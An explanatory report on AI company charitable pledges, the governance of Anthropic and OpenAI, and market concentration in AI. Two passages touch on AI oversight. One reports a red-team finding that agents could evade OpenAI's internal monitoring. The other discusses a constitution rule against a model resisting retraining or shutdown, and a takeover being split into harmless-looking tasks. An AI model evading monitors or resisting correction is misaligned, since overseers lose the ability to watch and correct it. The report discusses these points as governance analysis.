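Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, to its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this form lets the company switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups. The fund could, for instance, help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan also chose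 an LLC when they promised 99% of their Facebook shares in 2015.

An LLC of this kind is not a charity, so it does not have to pay out 5% a year as a private foundation does. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for spending the money, though Canelakes reported that it would disclose more in the coming months about how the fund is run. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could stop the company from changing the fund's purpose. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but that promise does not cover its other money, including the $40 million it gave this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

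The fund may also grow, because Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as *TechCrunch* reported, the first increase would become possible at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth more than $40 billion. The board could decline to add the shares, and shareholders might well object to the increase because it would reduce their stakes.

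Employees have made firmer commitments. About half take part in a programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. *TechCrunch* estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company would add $53 billion. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that Anthropic had recorded a large non-cash expense for charitable giving, which suggests that it treats the match as a real cost. But most employees are under a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling shares for up to 180 days after a listing. According to AsiaOne, many staff also cannot give away most of their shares before next spring.

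The seven co-founders' pledge has the largest headline value and the weakest legal force. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, and the 80% they pledged was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), published three weeks before the listing, valued the same shares at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. The higher offering price alone added more than $30 billion to the pledge's headline value.

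The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. They could give to working charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. That gift may be sincere, but it will also please an administration that Anthropic is fighting in court.

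The founders have repeated the pledge in a document that investors rely on, and breaking it would embarrass them and the company they run. Dario Amodei has also argued publicly that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. These facts make the founders more likely to give, but they would not help a charity if a founder decided not to. Any founder who wanted to be bound could sign an enforceable agreement with a named charity once the lock-up allows it.

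Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, went further last year by moving their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to AsiaOne. They may still influence how the nonprofit spends the money, but they can no longer keep it for themselves.

Anthropic said in October that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The fund accounts for 5%, the founders' pledge for about 8%, and employees' shares, including matches, for a little under 5%. The founders can revoke their pledge, which makes up nearly half of the total.

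The company has made smaller commitments that should pay out sooner. It promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other groups.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares and, as a charity, must use them for its mission. Its board therefore cannot take the money back the way an Anthropic founder could. But the law leaves open how fast the Foundation spends.

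OpenAI's nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million. After OpenAI's reorganisation that October, it held $140.2 billion of shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by *The New York Times* and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

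Its stake has probably grown a good deal in value since then. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the company at $730 billion before the investment it announced in February. If the $122 billion it raised in that round were the only significant issue of new shares since, the Foundation's 26% would have shrunk to about 22%. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth around $280 billion, not counting the Foundation's rights to more shares.

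The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, up from $7.6 million in 2024. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 American nonprofits as unrestricted grants, according to 理财随手记 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*. Comparing the 2025 total with $167 billion would be unfair, because the Foundation received its stake late in the year.

Over eight months in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved grants equal about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum because it is not a private foundation.

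In October 2025 OpenAI also announced that the Foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. At this year's pace, the Foundation would take about 17 years to approve that much. But the pace is rising quickly, and the Foundation had good reasons to start slowly. It had to hire staff, and it cannot sell shares in a private company as easily as Anthropic's shareholders will be able to sell theirs.

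Some of the OpenAI Foundation's grants leave recipients a lot of freedom. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, about $307,000 each on average, for local services, the arts and journalism. The nonprofits can choose any company's AI tools or none, which partly addresses the worry about donors deciding for other people. But the programme is for groups exploring how AI could help their communities, so it may still encourage them to adopt a technology that OpenAI sells.

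### Musk's foundation and the 5% rule

Private foundations do face a deadline, and Elon Musk's foundation shows how little it can require. The foundation had about $16 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and gave away nearly $400 million that year, down from a record $474 million in 2024. Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion*, reported where the money went:

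- More than $310 million went to The Foundation, another nonprofit that Musk set up, which runs a school in Bastrop, Texas, and plans to add a university.
- $20 million went to a donor-advised fund over which Musk has advisory control.
- $9.4 million went to a hospital foundation and $5.9 million to an anti-poverty group in Memphis, where his AI business has large data centres.

Gifts outside Musk's own circle therefore came to at most about $70 million, or 0.4% of the foundation's assets.

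Five per cent of $16 billion is $800 million, twice what the foundation gave. It may still have complied with the rule, because the 5% applies only to investment assets and a foundation can make up a shortfall the following year. But 观察者网's *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026) reports that *The Economist* found the foundation had missed the minimum for several years and was still about $400 million short at the end of 2024. A foundation that fails to catch up owes a tax on the shortfall.

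A grant to another nonprofit can count towards the 5% even if the recipient keeps the money. In the year to June 2025, Musk's school nonprofit received Tesla shares worth $407.3 million, sold none of them and spent $767,579, according to Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026), which cites the nonprofit's tax return. A defender can fairly say that a school planning a university needs an endowment and that most of the building costs come later. But people who read that Musk's foundation gave away $474 million in 2024 would probably not realise that most of it remained in Tesla shares.

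Musk says it is "very difficult" to give money away in a way that does real good. A donor who finds giving difficult could hire people to help, but his foundation has almost no staff. It has two other directors, and Musk reports working for it about an hour a week.

### The record of the Giving Pledge

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Musk signed in 2012. His foundation gave about $1.4 billion from 2021 to 2024, while his fortune grew by hundreds of billions. He hasn't broken the pledge, because he can still keep it in his will.

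The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group in Washington, reviewed the signers' record in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 166% after inflation. The institute judged that only one living couple among them, the former hedge fund manager John Arnold and his wife Laura, had given enough to meet the pledge. Of 22 signers who had died, eight had met it.

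The institute also estimated that the first American signers had given about $206 billion, roughly 80% of it to private foundations. Nobody can calculate the full amount signers gave to donor-advised funds, because the sponsoring charities do not have to say whose account a grant came from.

The Giving Pledge organisation called the review misleading, saying it relied on partial data and left out important kinds of giving. Public records do miss many anonymous and direct gifts, so the institute may have undercounted donations. Money in a foundation also isn't necessarily idle. Much of the $206 billion went to the Gates Foundation, which spends billions of dollars a year and plans to close in 2045.

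The test for living donors also depends heavily on the stock market. Suppose someone worth $2 billion gives away half, and the remaining $1 billion of shares then quadruples in value. The donor has now given only a fifth of the combined $5 billion and seems to have failed the test, although the gift was just as generous. Rising share prices can explain why a signer has fallen behind, but they also make it easier to give more.

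The figure for signers who have died is more informative because they can no longer catch up. Twenty-two people is a small group, and an estate can take years to settle or make gifts that never become public. But even if several more of them met the pledge through gifts the institute missed, a substantial share would still have fallen short. The pledge may also have persuaded some people to give more than they otherwise would have, which a count of kept promises doesn't measure.

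Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion and closed his foundation in 2020, three years before he died. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

### From $112 billion to a working charity

The Anthropic founders' pledge illustrates how a headline promise turns into charitable spending. The assumptions below are cautious but not extreme. They include an initial fall in the share price and no change after that.

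| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 80% of 1.69 billion shares at $83 | $112 billion |
| Share price | Falls to about $59, the price in the last private funding round | $79 billion |
| Revocability | Five of the seven founders, with equal stakes, keep their word | $57 billion |
| Lock-up and transfer | Founders give the shares to foundations or donor-advised funds in ten equal yearly parts from January 2028 | $28 billion given by the end of 2032 |
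| Payout | The recipients pay out 5% of their balance each year | $4 billion reaches working charities by the end of 2032 |
| Faster payout | The recipients pay out 20% instead | $13 billion by the same date |

The founders' lock-up can last until November 2027, but it could end earlier, and they can sell some shares sooner. Five of seven founders is a better record than that of the Giving Pledge signers who have died. A 5% payout is roughly the legal minimum for a private foundation, and 20% is somewhat below the average reported by donor-advised funds.

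Under more favorable assumptions, the share price stays at $83, all seven founders hand over everything in January 2028, and the recipients pay out 20% a year. About $75 billion would then reach working charities by the end of 2032. The gap between $4 billion and $75 billion depends more on timing than on the share price. In the cautious case with the faster payout, keeping the price at $83 would raise the total from $13 billion to about $19 billion. If the same five founders instead gave all their shares at once, the total would reach $38 billion even at the lower price.

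A foundation that spends its money over decades can wait for better opportunities, and any shares it holds may rise in the meantime. But people who think AI will transform the economy within a few years have less reason to wait, and workers who lose their jobs in 2028 will need help then.

### Forecasts of AI philanthropy

Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That would be about 6% more than the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025.

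The forecast of $37 billion a year is based on what donors intend to give. Anthropic's commitments and the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 assets total roughly $415 billion, and about 9% of that would have to be given away each year to reach the forecast. That is a far higher rate than the OpenAI Foundation or Musk's foundation has managed so far. Other AI donors could make up some of the difference, but a fall in share prices could cancel out their contribution.

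Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic. He expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they see how quickly the technology is changing things. He knows these donors well, but his company benefits when they open accounts. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, cautions that distributing charitable money is hard and "not an automatic step". Charities are already preparing to expand, but one that hires staff now in the hope of a founder's gift might have to pay them for several years before any money arrives.

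## Whether anyone can overrule the leaders of an AI company

Anthropic's founders would be no easier to overrule even if they completed every gift they have pledged. People can overrule a company's leader by dismissing them, stopping a particular decision or changing the rules that give the leader power. At an AI company, the decision that matters most to outsiders is often whether to release a new model, and the people who can dismiss the chief executive may have no direct say in that decision.

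### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share, with no claim on profits, that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic phased in this power over time and as it raised money, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

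The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

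Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which removes one obvious reason to put profit first. But none of the four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out. The founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

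The trust also has a board majority only when it fills its seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not named a replacement by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force then, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have used that power to block his own dismissal, but the trust's three directors would still have needed another director's support to dismiss him.

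### What the founders' share controls

The founders' special share, called Class F, decides almost everything that goes to a general shareholder vote, including who fills the other three board seats. As Wise pointed out, any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board, therefore need only two of the other five. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split the same way as ordinary shareholders' votes, the only case in which public investors could decide the result.

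Anthropic's founders divided their stock fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so none of them has a large enough stake to dominate the company alone. This arrangement is safer than control by one person. But the seven founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group, so they may check one another less than strangers would.

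The share lapses when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. But Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that founders can name successors in a confidential ranking, so the public may not know in advance who would take a founder's place.

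### Who can change or enforce Anthropic's rules

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without its trustees' consent. After reading the listing documents, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees side with them. Other employees hold a class of shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

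Requiring employees' agreement before the trust can be weakened gives a second group the power to refuse. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and they might not want to weaken a body that exists to restrain the company. But managers hire them, and most own shares that could lose value if the trust blocked a profitable product. They may also trust the founders more than four trustees they have never met.

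Enforcing the trust's terms is harder for outsiders. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors who want to sue must together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. At November's prices, 10% of the voting shares would cost very roughly $70 billion. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the terms, but the trust is supposed to restrain the last two.

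Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to refuse investors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more for the company in 2022 than its advisers thought it was worth, its directors had a duty to accept, even if they doubted that he would run it fairly. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent this, but Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure the benefit.

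### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Jared Kaplan, another founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

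Sharma describes one important exception. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly on the grounds that other companies' AI already creates similar risks, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The exception is well chosen, because a company in a race will find that excuse the most tempting. But somebody has to decide whether the company is relying heavily on that argument, and if management decides, it can avoid the extra approval by giving a different main reason.

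Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, *Time* reported. The company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may be right, but the change shows that a voluntary rule does little to constrain the company that wrote it.

The power to stop a release is also of little use if the company can't afford the delay. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills, customer contracts and staff pay. Anthropic's spending commitments to its cloud suppliers could make a long delay very expensive.

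### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

Only one nonprofit board has seriously tried to overrule the head of a leading AI company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the board controlled both the nonprofit and its business, and its members owed no duty to investors. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

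The directors gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on investors' confidence in the company. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

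The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. It found that a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff work for anyone else. A board that removes a popular leader needs the company's staff and computing suppliers to accept the decision, or it may be left in charge of a company with no staff. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if its directors ever dismissed Dario Amodei.

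The episode is weaker evidence that boards are powerless. These directors surprised their largest investor and did not persuade their own staff. A board that published a clear reason for its decision might have won. We also do not know whether the employees would have defended Altman in a dispute about a dangerous model. But the case gives some reason to doubt that employees will restrain a chief executive who abuses power, since their threat to leave put Altman back in charge.

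### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have left the nonprofit with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it, because both supervise charities. Instead, they obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI and agreed not to object to the restructuring it completed in October 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, so it could force out a chief executive by replacing any directors who refused to dismiss them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic gives its trust less power over releases.

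The directors of the business must also base decisions about safety and security only on OpenAI's mission, not on shareholders' profits (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Critics of the restructuring still think it conflicts with OpenAI's charitable purpose, but in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) they called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

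The main weakness is that many of the same people oversee both the company and the Foundation. Just after the restructuring, the two boards were almost identical, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and Altman sat on both. A director who approves a launch at the company's board meeting is unlikely to vote against it at the Foundation's.

Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. The two independent directors can question the Foundation's other directors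 but are too few to outvote them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, but it failed, and the directors who followed know what happened to their predecessors. Altman, or someone he designates, still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release.

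OpenAI also has to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and it cannot change its agreement with California on its own. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, which gives the public a little indirect influence over OpenAI's rules that it lacks over Anthropic's trust. But an attorney general has many other duties and may know little about an unreleased model. Law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

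### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to overrule OpenAI's leaders through the courts. He had helped found the nonprofit and given it tens of millions of dollars, and he accused Altman and others of betraying its purpose by building a business on it. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets the nonprofit controlled, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The restructuring therefore stands, but a donor losing his case does not settle whether it was good for the public. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public's interest because he owned a competing AI company. Few people without his fortune could have paid for such a case, so everyone else could realistically rely only on the attorneys general to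 check the company's leaders.

### How a minority of shares becomes a majority of votes

At Alphabet and Meta, founders keep control through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than the shares the public can buy. Suppose a founder owns 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 900 shares with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53%, while owning 10% of the company.

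If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares for a majority of the votes. That is 9.1% with ten votes per share and 4.8% with twenty. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares.

Super-voting shares usually become ordinary ones when a founder sells them or gives them away. If the founder in the example gave away 50 of the 100 shares, the founder's votes would fall to 500 of 1,450, or 34%. Large gifts therefore reduce this kind of founder's power, unless the shares go to an entity the founder controls, as Zuckerberg's did. By contrast, each Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same say in how Anthropic's Class F share is voted, according to Lichtenberg.

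Founders argue that extra votes let them plan for the long term without having to please impatient investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class have slightly lagged. This may be partly because the most promising founders can demand extra votes. Investors' returns also do not measure how a company treats people who own no shares.

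Zuckerberg both runs Meta and chairs its board. In 2019 about two-thirds of outside shareholders' votes supported an independent chair, but the proposal failed. Activist shareholders also raised children's safety at annual meetings for years while the company resisted. Legal pressure eventually got a response from Meta, but only after the alleged harm. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about children's safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

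Alphabet's chief executive is not a founder, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace the directors who employ him. Google DeepMind's managers answer to Alphabet. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the lab in 2014. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands.

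| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who decides on a release | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, if the trust's directors have enough votes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust must also approve in one kind of case | The board for company policies; founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz) |
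| OpenAI | The company's board, or the Foundation by replacing that board | The chief executive; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation, within its agreements with two attorneys general |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management | Page and Brin, through their votes at Alphabet |
| Meta | In practice, only Zuckerberg | Management | Zuckerberg |
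| SpaceX, including xAI | In practice, only Musk | Management | Musk |

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Trustees and foundation directors can use their power to intervene only if they know when something is wrong, and most of what they hear comes from the managers they oversee. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let some outsiders look for themselves.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the testing nonprofit METR would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed part of the company's work and publishes independently,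 although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

None of these evaluators can block a release or any other company decision. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can publish a warning, or stop taking part and explain why. METR's report on Anthropic's research showed that the company can also redact the evidence evaluators find most informative.

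Publicity can still change what a company does. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents working inside the company. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to escape notice. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, but it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. However, OpenAI had its own reasons to fix this problem. A company would find it harder to act on an evaluator's warning if that meant giving up a profitable launch.

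### Promises written into a model's behaviour

A company can also train its models to refuse to help anyone, including its own leaders, take power illegitimately. Anthropic tries to do this with the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which says Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to be a check like the one soldiers and officials have provided against coups by disobeying orders.

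Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by how people gain it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they act openly. One of the constitution's few absolute rules forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. An absolute rule is harder to argue around than a general principle, but this one works only if Claude detects what it is helping with, and someone planning a takeover could divide the work into tasks that each look harmless.

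Anthropic writes Claude's constitution and can change it. Under the constitution, Claude should not resist retraining or shutdown, even when it disagrees, because a model with flawed values might otherwise prevent people from correcting it. That is a sensible precaution with current AI, but it means whoever controls training can replace a model that refuses with one that obeys. Customers cannot override the highest rules in OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, but OpenAI can change them.

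Such refusals therefore restrain customers and junior staff much more than they restrain the company's leaders. They could still slow a chief executive down, because retraining a model takes time and, for now, requires engineers who might object or tell someone. Anthropic could make the passages on power harder to remove by requiring the trust's approval for any change, and by letting METR check that the models used inside the company follow them too.

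## How concentration in AI is measured and regulated

If nobody inside an AI company can reliably overrule its leaders, competitors and regulators might still restrain them. Customers can leave a company that behaves badly only if it has serious rivals, so the number of rivals matters. Economists' standard method for estimating that number produces estimates from one to almost nine in AI, depending on which part of the industry they measure.

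### How the concentration index works

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of every company in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.8 in this example.

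American competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. They use the index mainly to review mergers. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, their combined contribution to the index would rise from 800 to 1,600. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. High concentration is not illegal in itself, since a company may have won its customers by making a better product.

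### How AI markets score

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The squares of those shares add up to 1,293. No other company had more than 4%, and the smaller companies together add only about 65 points, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,360. The squares of the three leaders' shares added up to 1,410 a year earlier, so this market has become slightly less concentrated.

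Other parts of the industry score very differently:

| Market | Date | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 2025 | 10,000 | 1 |
| AI chips | 2025 | About 7,400 to 7,600 | 1.3 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | Third quarter of 2026 | About 1,360 | 7.4 |
| Model services | First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
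| Use of models on one platform | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Chatbots, website visits | May 2026 | About 3,700 | 2.7 |
| Chatbots, website and app sessions | September 2026 | At least 6,560 | 1.5 |

The figures for chip machines, memory and use on one platform come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Akimitsu also reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI chips. That share alone contributes 7,396 points, and a single rival with the rest of the market would add only 196. Akimitsu argues that the public debate focuses on models and cloud computing, the least concentrated parts of the industry, and neglects the suppliers behind them.

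His score for models may be too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a platform that sends software developers' requests to many companies' models, and its users probably switch more readily than most customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for model services at 2,086, down from 4,558 three years earlier, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper labels this market "moderately concentrated" because it uses an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market still counts as highly concentrated.

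Grouping models by country changes the result again. Chinese models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter and American ones 33%, which gives an index of about 5,400. The index of 1,149 is therefore some reassurance to people worried about one company dominating AI, but little to those worried about two governments doing so.

ChatGPT's measured share of consumer chatbot use depends heavily on whether the count includes mobile apps. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT about 53% of visits to chatbot websites in May, Google's Gemini 27–28% and Claude close to 9%. But according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had over 81% of combined website and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Graphite's *Five Percent* estimates that 83% of ChatGPT use happens in mobile apps, which probably explains most of the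 gap. The six chatbots did not include Meta AI, which billions of people can open inside apps they already have, so ChatGPT's true share may be lower than 81%.

The power a large market share gives a company also depends on how easily customers can switch. Chatbot users can switch easily, but chipmakers that need the most advanced chip-printing machines can buy them only from ASML, a Dutch company.

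### Why a cheap input can still give someone power

Akimitsu shows that for some of the materials AI depends on, losing access to supply is a bigger danger than a monopolist charging too much, which is what economists usually worry about. A small rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If the metal gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, for example, a 10% increase in its price would make the chip only 0.01% more expensive. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip at all.

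China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024. This power to cut off a buyer resembles what Pettit calls domination more closely than high prices do. American competition law can do little about this power because the monopolist is a foreign state.

### Computing power and shared owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies rent out much of it, so the owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

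- OpenAI used about 1.74 million.
- Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, though the plausible range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.
- Anthropic used about 1.19 million.
- Meta's AI laboratory used about 1 million.
- SpaceX's AI business used about 0.62 million.

The index for these five companies is about 2,220, barely above the minimum of 2,000 for any five, so none of them dominates the others in computing power. Together they used about 38% of the 16 million or so that may have been running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also puts their share at probably under half.

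That could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their supply every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch offers this only as a simple illustration. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the two companies could not keep growing that fast unless the whole industry also expanded much faster.

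The index also treats companies as independent even when one owns part of another. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, as Microsoft is in OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

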